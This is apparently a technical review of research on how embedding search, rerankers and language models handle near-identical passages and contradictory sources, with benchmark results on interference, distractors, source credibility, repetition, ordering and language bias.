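Another approach keeps one vector for every token instead of one for the whole passage. The system compares each token of the question with each token of the passage, and a common scoring rule, MaxSim, adds up the best matches:

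score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)

Representing a text with a set of vectors keeps details that a single vector might lose. Wikum and colleagues trained a model of this kind further on LIMIT, and it then found 99.8% of the right documents for new questions. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some search tasks a single vector must be exponentially large, while a set of vectors can stay fairly small.

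MaxSim is still poor at rejecting a sentence whose words match but whose meaning differs. Ralev and colleagues tested it on 5,964 pairs of sentences in which a small edit had changed the meaning, and it scored them almost as high as identical sentences. Every word in "the dog bit the man" has a counterpart in "the man bit the dog", so the sum of the best matches barely reflects who bit whom. On ordinary search tests, MaxSim was the most consistent of the methods they tried for reordering results without retraining the embedding model, so a high score on those tests is not evidence that a system can separate near-identical passages.

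Ralev and colleagues had more success with a small neural network that used the whole grid of token similarities instead of only the best matches. When they trained this network together with the embedding model, it reliably gave low scores to the altered sentences. However, they trained it on the same general kinds of edits that they tested it on, so the result may not carry over to other differences, such as a changed date.

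### Reading the question and the passage together

A reranker is a model that scores or reorders the results of an earlier search by reading the question and a passage together. Unlike an embedding model, it doesn't have to convert the passage into a vector before receiving the question. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 descriptions from the small version of LIMIT and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it found both correct descriptions for every question. The best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the correct descriptions in its top two.

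Reading every passage in a large collection for each question would take far too long, so rerankers work on a shortlist and can't recover a passage that the first search missed. On the full version of LIMIT, a reranker given an embedding model's top 100 results would usually not receive most of the right descriptions. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier work showing that wrong results build up as a collection grows, and faster for embeddings than for methods based on words.

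Near-identical passages are less likely to have this problem, because their vectors are so close that they tend to reach the shortlist together. The reranker can then pick the 2020 trial over the 2019 one because the question names the year, but it can't use the question to choose between the page that gives 1889 and the page that gives 1899, because both answer it.

### Exact lookup and filters

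Zahn and Chana's own solution is to match exact details when similarity can't separate the results. Their system calculates how similar the results are to one another. If the average is above 0.85, it picks out key terms in the question and adds 0.5 to a document's score for each one that the document shares. That far outweighs the tiny differences in similarity within a group. They compared this with leaving the key matching on all the time:

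| Method | Right document first, near-identical groups | nDCG@10, general search test |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 20% | 0.645 |
| Key matching always on | 100% | 0.619 |
| Key matching above 0.85 | 100% | 0.645 |

The threshold worked because the results' average similarity differed so much between the two tests, at 0.90 for the near-identical documents and 0.47 for the general test. It might work less well on a collection that mixes both kinds of document.

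They also propose storing facts as records instead of passages. Each record has a subject, a property, a value and optional details such as the source and date. A small language model identifies the subject and property the user is asking about, and the system fetches the record filed under exactly that pair. This gave the right answer to every question at every size they tested, but ordinary embedding search on the same collection did too.

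Exact lookup depends on each pair of subject and property having only one value, which Zahn and Chana ensured when they built the collection. If one record gave the Eiffel Tower's opening year as 1889 and another gave it as 1899, both would belong under the same entry. The database could keep both or let one overwrite the other, but the lookup has no way to determine which is correct. Names can also fail to identify a subject. In the two test sets of *HELEA* (2026), a benchmark for matching records across databases, 99% and 100% of the difficult wrong candidates have exactly the same name as the right one. A system has to distinguish them by other details, such as a birth date or an employer.

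A search system can filter passages by date or source, which may bear on whether they are true. Kersting and colleagues divided their collection of US federal regulations by year, because each year's edition overrides the earlier ones. A search limited to the latest edition can't return a superseded version of a rule, however similar its wording. The method suits regulations because they have reliable dates and it is clear which version counts. It would not help with pages about the Eiffel Tower, because a page from this year could misprint a date that an older page gives correctly. Filtering by source could help, but only if someone has already judged which sources to trust.

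### Searching more than once

A language model can also run several searches, rewording the question each time. Weller and colleagues observe that such search agents lead to much more specific queries, citing BrowseComp, a test whose questions each contain five or more conditions. Specific queries give keyword search more to match, but they also require more unusual combinations of documents, where the theorem's limit on single vectors applies.

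When two pages disagree about a date, a second search can look for evidence that neither page contains. A model that finds both 1889 and 1899 could look up the date of the World's Fair for which Eiffel's company built the tower. None of these experiments measured how often models run such a search or how often it leads them to the true claim. If many pages have copied 1899 from one another, further searches may only return more copies.

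## Can a model keep similar items apart when told which one is wanted?

A search for a 2020 drug trial may put the reports from 2019, 2020 and 2021 in the model's context, though only the 2020 report answers the question. The model faces the same task when a user asks for a patient's latest blood pressure reading, or for the third of several poems it wrote earlier in a conversation. To answer correctly, it only has to keep the items apart and pick the one that fits the description, which takes no knowledge of medicine or poetry.

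### Why items with the same label compete

A model finds the relevant part of its context through attention, an operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, which gives every earlier token a score s. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

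weight of item i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Finally, it mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a health record with three blood pressure readings: 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. All three are labelled "BP", so a question about blood pressure matches them about equally well, and only their order shows which one is current.

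Suppose the model detects the order of the readings and scores the last one 3 above each of the others. With n readings, the last one's weight is e³/(e³ + n − 1), which is 95% with two readings, 69% with 10, 17% with 100 and 5% with 400. To keep a weight of 90% among 400 readings, its score would need to be about 8.2 above the others. Real models apply attention many times in each layer and may narrow the choice in steps, so these figures illustrate the competition but don't predict accuracy.

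### Asking for the latest value

Wang and Sun tested models on long streams of entries such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: plunger". The main experiment had 46 categories, each with between 3 and 400 values, and they shuffled the entries so that no category came up twice in a row. In the prompt, they named the categories before and after the stream and asked for the last value of each. At the largest setting, the stream contained 18,354 outdated values.

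In every model tested, from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, each doubling of the number of values per category lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models. The medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy, but at 400 values all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to 0%, while the large ones were still fairly accurate.

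More values also make the text longer, which could itself cause the errors. Wang and Sun therefore kept the text the same length and changed only how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked for two categories but less than 5% of the time when asked for all 46, so the length of the text alone can't explain the errors. But reporting 46 categories also takes a longer reply than reporting two, and the experiment does not separate the effect of a longer reply from that of competing values.

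When the stream had few values, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. With more values, the wrong answers came from much further back. With the most values, models increasingly gave one of the first few values or a word that had never appeared in the stream.

Telling the models to ignore the old values barely helped. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream. At 100 values per category, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and the errors now clustered around the instruction. In another version, models first had to output the answer's location in the text. They correctly gave it as the end, but were no better at retrieving the answer. Step-by-step reasoning improved the results in only one of four pairs of models, though those tests stopped at about 100 values because the reasoning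 used up the models' output limit.

Wang and Sun found one trick that did work. Shortly before the end of the stream, they inserted a question about the current values, a made-up reply from the assistant, and a new request covering the remaining entries. With 150 values per category, Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well as it normally did with 30 to 45. The trick seems to make a model treat the earlier entries as a finished task, so it is unsuitable when a user also needs the old values, for example to see whether a patient's blood pressure is rising.

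### First values and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave a similar test to 39 models and added the reverse question. Each model had to give either the first value in every category or the latest, from the same streams. On average, the models got 96% of the first values right with 50 values per category and 25% with 300. Their accuracy on the latest values fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300.

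All 39 models did better on first values overall, so old values interfered with new ones (proactive interference) more than the reverse (retroactive interference). People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments.

The gap varied widely between models. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's accuracy across all settings in a score with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values but only 22.0 on latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. Individual models' scores call for some caution, because GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1 even though GPT-5's listed accuracy with 300 values is 38% and o1's is 100%.

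Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early entries have an advantage because every later token can attend to them, while only the few tokens after a late entry can attend to it. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it by looking inside a model.

The two studies disagree about whether larger models resist old values better. Model size and context length together explained 26% of the differences between models in Wang and Sun's data, almost all of it due to size. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, size explained 6%, which could easily be chance. But many of the model sizes they used are estimates, and they list GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, at the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5. Their result is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

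They also classified about 15,000 errors from a wider group of 54 models. When the question was about the latest value, 56% of the errors were older values from the right category. Words that had never appeared in the stream made up less than 1%, so these models rarely invented answers, unlike Wang and Sun's models at the highest settings.

More than 97% of the wrong retrievals contained no sign of doubt. That figure includes replies that gave no value for a category. These made up about 45% of the errors, and a user could notice them. An outdated value is harder to spot because it looks exactly like a right answer.

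### Finding one reply among eight

Newer models have made rapid progress on a related test called multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). The model being tested is given a long conversation in which a user asks a model for essays, poems and other texts on different topics, and it has to reproduce the reply to one particular request (Jain and Velingker, 2026, *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*).

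In the hardest version, eight of the requests are nearly identical. A user might have asked for a poem about rain eight times, and the model might have to return the third one. A model that finds all eight poems but can't identify the third would pick the right one 12.5% of the time.

A scorer can require an exact copy or give partial credit for matching text. The choice affects what a score means, because a model might pick the right poem and get one word wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, lists percentages for the version with eight requests without naming the measure:

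| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Astra scored 100% in the shorter conversations, which means it made no errors under either measure, so it evidently kept all eight replies apart. In the longer conversations, it lost 3.7 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, lost 26.2. These are OpenAI's own results, and they show each model's best score across its reasoning settings.

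In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently ran the same kind of test on 26 earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and counted only exact matches. They averaged each model's scores over a range of lengths, giving wider intervals more weight. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.2 over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but 47.3 when they extended the range to 1 million. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85.0 to 49.7.

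The interval from 512,000 to 1 million tokens makes up about half of the longer average, so both models must have done badly on very long texts. Competition between similar items may not be the only reason, because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model, which could remove the reply the model was supposed to find.

Their results show how hard the test still was for models released shortly before GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but can't confirm OpenAI's figures for those two. The interference studies used even older models. Wang and Sun finished testing in May 2025, and the newest models in Chattaraj and Raj's comparison are from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. Their tests are also harder in one respect, because a model must track 46 categories with hundreds of values each. Astra's success with eight similar requests is strong evidence of progress, but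 we can't infer from it how Astra would do with 400.

### Near misses in a long text

Jain and Velingker's own test has far more material to check. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random words, or 128,000 tokens, and asked for the one place where five words in a row were in alphabetical order. They then added eight decoys, each a run of five words that would have been in order if two neighbouring words had not changed places. In one version the decoys were scattered through the list, and in another they were close to the correct run. These are the results for two models with high reasoning effort:

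| List | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 97% | 62% |
| Eight decoys, scattered | 1% | 0% |
| Eight decoys, close to the correct run | 98% | 70% |

The decoys were equally similar to the correct run in both versions, so similarity alone did not cause the collapse. The models usually picked the right candidate when the candidates were close together, but had to find and check them across the whole list when they were scattered.

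In a second task, the five words had to meet spelling conditions, such as starting or ending with certain letters. Decoys that met some of the conditions cut Opus 4.6's accuracy from 99% to 7% and GPT-5.4's from 93% to 5%.

Most failures happened because a model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens, which included its reasoning, so many of the errors are unfinished searches rather than wrong choices. With a higher limit, GPT-5.4 improved to 92% on the list without decoys, but scores on the harder versions stayed below those on the basic one. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

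### Passages that distract

In retrieval-augmented generation, the competing items are usually passages on the same subject, and only some of them answer the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage without the answer misleads a model. They gave the model a question q and one such passage p, and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

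DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A value near 0 means the model identifies the passage as useless, and a value near 1 means it almost always treats the passage as an answer. A model might also answer from its stored knowledge, which would raise the value for every passage, so Amiraz and colleagues mainly use the measure to compare passages for the same question.

They got distractors by searching Wikipedia and taking the highest-ranked passages that did not contain the answer. In a variation, they subtracted the embedding of the right answer from the embedding of the question, so that passages related to the question but not to its answer would rank higher.

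In the second method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four kinds of distractors. One kind was a passage on a related topic. For the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, it might give his son's date of birth. The other three gave a wrong answer in an imagined situation, denied a wrong answer, or presented one as uncertain.

Ordinary search followed by a reranker produced the most distracting passages on average, and passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those lower down. A passage has to resemble an answer to rank highly, and that resemblance can mislead the model reading it. Among passages that were written rather than retrieved, those that stated a wrong answer with uncertainty were the most distracting, and those on a related topic were the least. Different models tended to struggle with the same passages.

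To see whether this affects answers, Amiraz and colleagues put the right passage in the prompt together with a distractor. They called a distractor hard if its distracting effect was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. For three of their seven models, the table gives the share of correct answers with the right passage alone, then the percentage points lost when a distractor was added:

| Model | Right passage alone | Lost with a weak distractor | Lost with a hard distractor |
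|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

A hard distractor lowered all seven models' scores by 6 to 11 points. Models sometimes gave an answer that the distractor itself said was false. For example, one question was which film featured Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, while the distractor described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

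### What training on distractors improves

Amiraz and colleagues then trained two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. They compared three versions of this training. Two used ordinary search results, with or without reranking. The third used the most distracting passages they could find or generate, and included the right passage for only half of the questions. On new questions from the same collection, Llama 3.1 8B gave these shares of correct answers:

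| Passages used in training | Right passage missing | Right passage present |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 12.8% | 56.7% |
| Search results | 21.0% | 62.4% |
| Reranked search results | 19.9% | 63.2% |
| Hard distractors | 32.0% | 59.8% |

Training on hard distractors helped this model most when the right passage was missing and the model had to ignore the context and answer from stored knowledge. When the right passage was present, this training worked slightly less well than training on ordinary search results.

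The smaller Llama 3.2 3B gained more. On WebQA, another question set, it got 49.7% right overall after training on hard distractors, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary search results.

### Does the order of the passages matter?

Models tend to use text near the beginning or end of a prompt more than text in the middle, so the order of several similar passages could affect which one a model relies on. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found in controlled tests that moving the right passage changed accuracy by up to 5 points. With Qwen 2.5 7B and four weak distractors, accuracy was 82.7% when the right passage came last of five and 79.0% when it came second.

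The same model was also more likely to answer from a hard distractor placed at the beginning or end of the prompt than from one in the middle.

The two effects largely cancel out with real search results. For more than 60% of questions, the top 10 results of an embedding search included at least one hard distractor, usually near the top, where the right passages also tend to be. Moving the top results to the model's preferred positions therefore gives both kinds of passage more influence. Cuconasu and colleagues tried several ways of ordering the top five results, and none did significantly better than a random order. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best ordering reached 71.7% and a random one 71.0%. They tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used no more than 10 passages, so position could matter more with much longer contexts.

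Better ordering would only help a model find the item that the question describes. A model that gives 125 as the latest blood pressure reading has answered correctly even if a nurse mistyped the number. Astra's scores on MRCR show that it can return the reply a user asked for, whether or not that reply is accurate. When asked what year the Eiffel Tower opened, a model can't use the question to choose between a page with 1889 and a page with 1899, because both fit it.

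## When sources contradict each other, which claim does a model adopt?

When two pages answer the same question differently, a model should choose between them based on how often each source is right and whether the sources that agree on an answer reached it independently.

Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and three sources that are each right 60% of the time say 1899. Assume that these are the only possible answers and that nothing else favours either one. The better source multiplies the odds on 1889 by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the others multiplies the odds on 1899 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the three are independent, the odds on 1889 are

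9 / 1.5³ ≈ 2.7 to 1

which is a probability of about 73%. If the three pages are copies of one text, they count as a single source, and the odds on 1889 are 9/1.5, or 6 to 1. Six independent sources of the weaker kind would outweigh the better one, but no number of copies would.

Independence matters even more when a source can be wrong in many ways. Suppose there are three possible years, and a source that errs is equally likely to give either wrong year. Three independent sources are then unlikely to make the same mistake, and the odds become 1.5 to 1 in favour of 1899. If the three sources are copies, the odds stay at 6 to 1 in favour of 1889.

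Real pages don't come with a known accuracy, so a model has to estimate it from clues such as who published the page.

### What difference does the source's name make?

For an early test described in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web paragraphs that support opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", without web addresses or dates, and counted how often its answer agreed with each. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude Instant, are now several generations old.

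A paragraph's relevance to the question affected which claim models adopted far more than signs of credibility did. Models adopted a paragraph's claim substantially more often when Wan and colleagues added an opening line saying that the text was about the question, though this line gave no evidence for the claim. Adding scientific references had little effect or a slightly negative one. The models' own ratings of how convincing a paragraph was were also only weakly related to which claim they adopted.

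Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of naming the source. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, companies and other subjects. The tables in each pair gave different but plausible values for one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or named person, and asked a model which value was right.

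They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. For a pair of tables A and B, the source preference is

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

If a model gives claim A a probability of 52% without sources and 70% when A comes from a newspaper and a competing claim B from a social media user, its preference for the newspaper is 18 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues showed each pair in both orders to cancel out order effects.

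Every model favoured a table with a source over one labelled "No source available". In the models' combined ranking, government agencies came first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

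This ranking seems a reasonable starting point, but the experiment can't show that it makes models more accurate, because the sources are invented and neither value is true. Developers also can't reliably discover a model's preferences by asking about them. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers in 38 of 195 cases reversed the preference found with the tables.

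### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against a claim from social media, and varied how the social media claim appeared. They measured how far each version moved the models' preference from where it stood when each claim appeared once with one source:

| Social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points |
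| Two identical tables, credited to two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both credited to one user | 30.0 points |

The models responded strongly to a second copy of the claim and only weakly to a second user's name, even though a second user might add independent evidence and a second copy from the same user adds none. In both versions with two tables, all 13 models switched to favouring the social media claim. They continued to favour the government agency when both names were on one table.

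The models also mostly favoured a repeated claim with no source over a sourced claim that appeared only once. A model could therefore adopt the wrong year if a search returns several copies of a page giving 1899, even if the search also returns a better source.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training, which they tried on Gemma 3 4B. They kept an unchanged copy of the model, T, and trained a second copy, S, to minimise

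0.2 × D(T(once), S(once)) + 0.8 × D(T(once), S(repeated))

Here "once" is a prompt that shows each table once, "repeated" is the same prompt with one table duplicated, and D measures the distance between two sets of answer probabilities. Both terms push S towards the answer the original model gave before any repetition.

They combined this training with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility. Repeating an unsourced claim that contradicted a government agency had shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points before the change, but shifted it by only 9.6 points afterwards. When neither claim was repeated, the model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the model also lost some of its sensitivity to sources. The training used only newspapers and named people as sources, which suggests that the effect carries over to other kinds of source.

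The method teaches a model to disregard repetition, but according to the odds calculation, the model should still give weight to independent agreement. After training, two tables from two users had an effect closer to that of one table with both names, so the model may have learned to discount a second independent source as well as a second copy. The duplicates were also exact, so software could have removed them. Copies on the web are often reworded, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether their method would work on those.

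### An encyclopedia against fan fiction

The sources in that experiment differed only in name, whereas *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used documents that also differed in style. GPT-4o wrote about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling pages of unknown origin. Each document carried a matching web address. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

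The prompt told the models to evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman set three tasks:

- **Unreliable source alone.** Only an untrustworthy document contains an answer, and the model should reply "I don't know".
- **Contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- **Summary.** The two documents contain different facts, and the model should leave out those from the unreliable one.

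These are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, where there was one, was in the style of *Britannica*:

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.8% | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

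OpenAI's o3 almost always gave the encyclopedia's figure when it had both the encyclopedia and the story, so it evidently could tell which document was better. But when it had only the story, it repeated the story's figure almost every time.

Models that reason before they answer did much better on contradictions than models that don't. Size made less difference. Llama 3.3 70B did no better overall than Llama 3.1 8B, and it gave a wrong response to 45.8% of the questions where the *New York Times* contradicted Reddit. All the models had more trouble dismissing Reddit than the other unreliable sources. That is arguably sensible, since Reddit posts are sometimes accurate and Ahdritz and Kleiman class the site as potentially trustworthy.

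Another test used 413 pairs of real news articles, each pairing one from Reuters with one from a site with a record of unreliable reporting. A trivial contradiction, such as the colour of someone's shirt, was inserted into each pair. Error rates were higher than with the generated documents, at 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and 28.8% for GPT-4o. Both articles in a pair were news reports, so style was a weaker clue to which one was reliable.

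Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24.0% on 150 of these pairs, but it adopted the unreliable claim in at most about 2% of cases. The test counts "I don't know" as an error, and Gemini gave that reply 22% of the time. In one such reply, it said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but that it didn't know whether Colin Powell's shirt was yellow or pink. Ahdritz and Kleiman see this as a failure to act on a correct judgement. It is a milder failure than naming the wrong colour, because the more trustworthy source can be mistaken.

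The newest models tested, o3 and o4-mini, date from April 2025. They had low error rates on contradictions, so later reasoning models can probably also handle differences in credibility this stark. The summary results give less reason for optimism, because o3 did worse on them than GPT-4o.

### When the evidence looks equally good

A false claim may also come from a source that looks as good as the true one. Yang and colleagues made many of their misinformation items by having GPT-5 write false evidence in the style of real research findings, including references to experiments. One item asks whether metformin, a diabetes drug, reduces established lung fibrosis in mice by activating a particular enzyme. According to one real finding it does, and according to two fabricated ones it doesn't. A model can't identify the right answer from the style or number of statements, so it has to rely on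 what it learned in training.

When sources conflict about dates, the text usually contains the answer, but the model may have to work it out. One question is where a researcher called Alvaro Mata worked or studied in 2030. An article about Cleveland State University places him there in the early 2000s. Another, dated December 2038, says he has just completed 14 years at Macquarie University, so he must have been there since 2024.

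A third group contains a flawed or conflicting line of reasoning. In one item, the evidence includes the statements that Miroslav Venhoda was a choral conductor, that all choral conductors are musicians and that some musicians love music. Other statements support or undermine the conclusion that he loved music, and the right answer is "uncertain".

These are the shares of right answers for all seven models:

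| Model | Different dates | Misinformation | Faulty or conflicting reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.2% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on misinformation in Yang and colleagues' test, but it did well when Ahdritz and Kleiman set a reliable source against an obviously unreliable one. The two tests used different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, we would expect this difference if the model relies on visible signs of credibility, because Yang and colleagues' false evidence was written to imitate them.

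For the other three conflict types (shared names, different levels of detail and differing opinions), the models had to summarise all sides evenly. To measure how much each piece of evidence contributed, Yang and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

They start with v(S), the average log probability per token that a separate small model gives to the summary when it sees only the pieces of evidence in the set S. A piece's contribution is how much it raises v, averaged over the possible orders of adding the pieces. With two pieces, the contribution of the first is

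φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

Suppose v is −3.0 with no evidence, −1.5 with piece 1, −2.5 with piece 2 and −1.2 with both. Then φ₁ is 1.4 and φ₂ is 0.4, so piece 1 accounts for 78% of the total increase in v. Scores computed this way agreed moderately with human ratings, about as well as two people agreed with each other.

### First, last or neither

The first piece of evidence contributed the most in all seven models. In summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, it accounted for 69.0% of the total when people shared a name, compared with roughly 34% if every piece had contributed equally. Its share was 38.4% when the evidence differed in detail and 35.0% when it differed in opinion, where equal shares would have been roughly 19% and 22%.

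Yang and colleagues then shuffled the evidence, and whichever piece came first still contributed the most. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first piece's share was 59.0%, 35.3% and 47.4% on the three types. The advantage therefore comes largely from position. Shuffling can keep the same source from benefiting every time, but each summary will still lean towards whichever source comes first.

Ahdritz and Kleiman's results on order are more mixed. They compared accuracy when the reliable document came before the unreliable one with accuracy when it came after, for 12 pairs of sources:

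| Model | Pairs with a clear order effect | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 of 12 | Earlier |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 12 | Later |
| o3-mini | 3 of 12 | Mixed |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 of 12 | Later |

When Wikipedia contradicted Reddit, Llama was about 19 points more accurate if Wikipedia came first, while GPT-4o was about 22 points less accurate.

The two studies agree on Llama, the only model family for which both measured the effect of order. Yang and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, o3-mini or Gemma. They also measured how much of the evidence went into a summary, whereas Ahdritz and Kleiman measured which of two figures a model gave. A summary often covers its sources in order, so the first source could easily have more influence on a summary than on a model's choice of a single number. The evidence supports the claim that some models favor early material in some tasks, but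 not that models generally adopt the first claim they read.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the preference inside two of their models. They recorded the activations at the end of a prompt containing all the evidence, and compared them with the average activations from prompts that each contained one piece. The two should have been close if the model used all the evidence equally, but at every layer the activations for the full prompt were shifted from that average towards those for the first piece.

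They used this difference to steer the model. For each layer, they calculated

u = (μ̄ − c̄) / ‖μ̄ − c̄‖

where c̄ is the average activation for the full prompts and μ̄ is the average for the prompts with one piece. They then added u to the model's activations at every step while it wrote its answer. This requires no training, but it does require access to the model's internals. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the method with an existing one that strengthens the influence of the context as a whole:

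| Conflict | No steering | Stronger context | Steering towards balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different dates | 19.5% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Misinformation | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Faulty or conflicting reasoning | 24.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% |

Much of the gain also appeared with the existing method, so correcting the preference for early evidence explains only part of it. For gpt-oss-20b, steering towards balance raised accuracy by 10.0 points on the reasoning items, 4.2 on misinformation and 0.9 on dates. Balance is the right aim when summarizing differing opinions, but with misinformation it can only stop a false claim from benefiting from its position. A model that gives every piece of evidence equal weight still has no reason to choose the true claim.

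### The language of the source

The language of a page can also affect which claim a model adopts. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) put two contradictory sentences into collections of real news articles. One sentence might say that John Delcroft was the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax, an invented band, and the other that it was John Quellman. They then swapped the languages of the two sentences and the articles around them, and changed nothing else. A model has followed the language if it names Delcroft when that sentence is in English and Quellman when the other one is.

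The researchers tested 12 models using Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025), the newest model in any study of contradictory sources described here.

On average, the models preferred claims in each of the other languages to claims in Russian. In collections of about 25,000 words, GPT-5 mini chose the English sentence over the Russian one both before and after the swap in 93 of 120 comparisons, and chose the Russian one both times in only 4. Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language determine the answer in at least 90% of cases, but they divide by 1,200, the number of comparisons across all ten language pairs. For this model and this pair, the answer followed the language in 97 of 120 comparisons, or 81%.

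The researchers found no matching weakness when the whole collection was in Russian, so poor comprehension does not explain the result. The amount of training text doesn't seem to explain it either, because many models preferred Turkish to English. In the longest collections, Chinese did best on average, but GPT-5.2 preferred English to Chinese by 72 comparisons to 5. Models developed in China and in the West had broadly similar preferences.

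Several models also favoured sources written in the language of the question. When Command R7B, a small model from the Canadian company Cohere, chose between sources by language, it picked the Russian one every time if the question was in Russian, but only 2% of the time if the question was in English. Two people who ask the same question about the same documents in different languages may therefore get different answers. Östling and Kurfalı warn that someone spreading a falsehood could exploit this by choosing which language to publish it in.

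### Conflicts that go unmentioned

If two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source, a model has no good basis for choosing. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. When no sources were named, eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and OLMo 2 32B gave it 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the most, 59.4%. Naming the sources changed these figures only slightly for most models.

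A model may adopt one claim even if its activations contain information about the conflict. Yang and colleagues' classifier suggested that Llama 3.1 8B's activations contain this information. The classifier could detect conflicting dates and shared names from the early layers, but misinformation and reasoning conflicts only in later ones. The pattern was similar in gpt-oss-20b.

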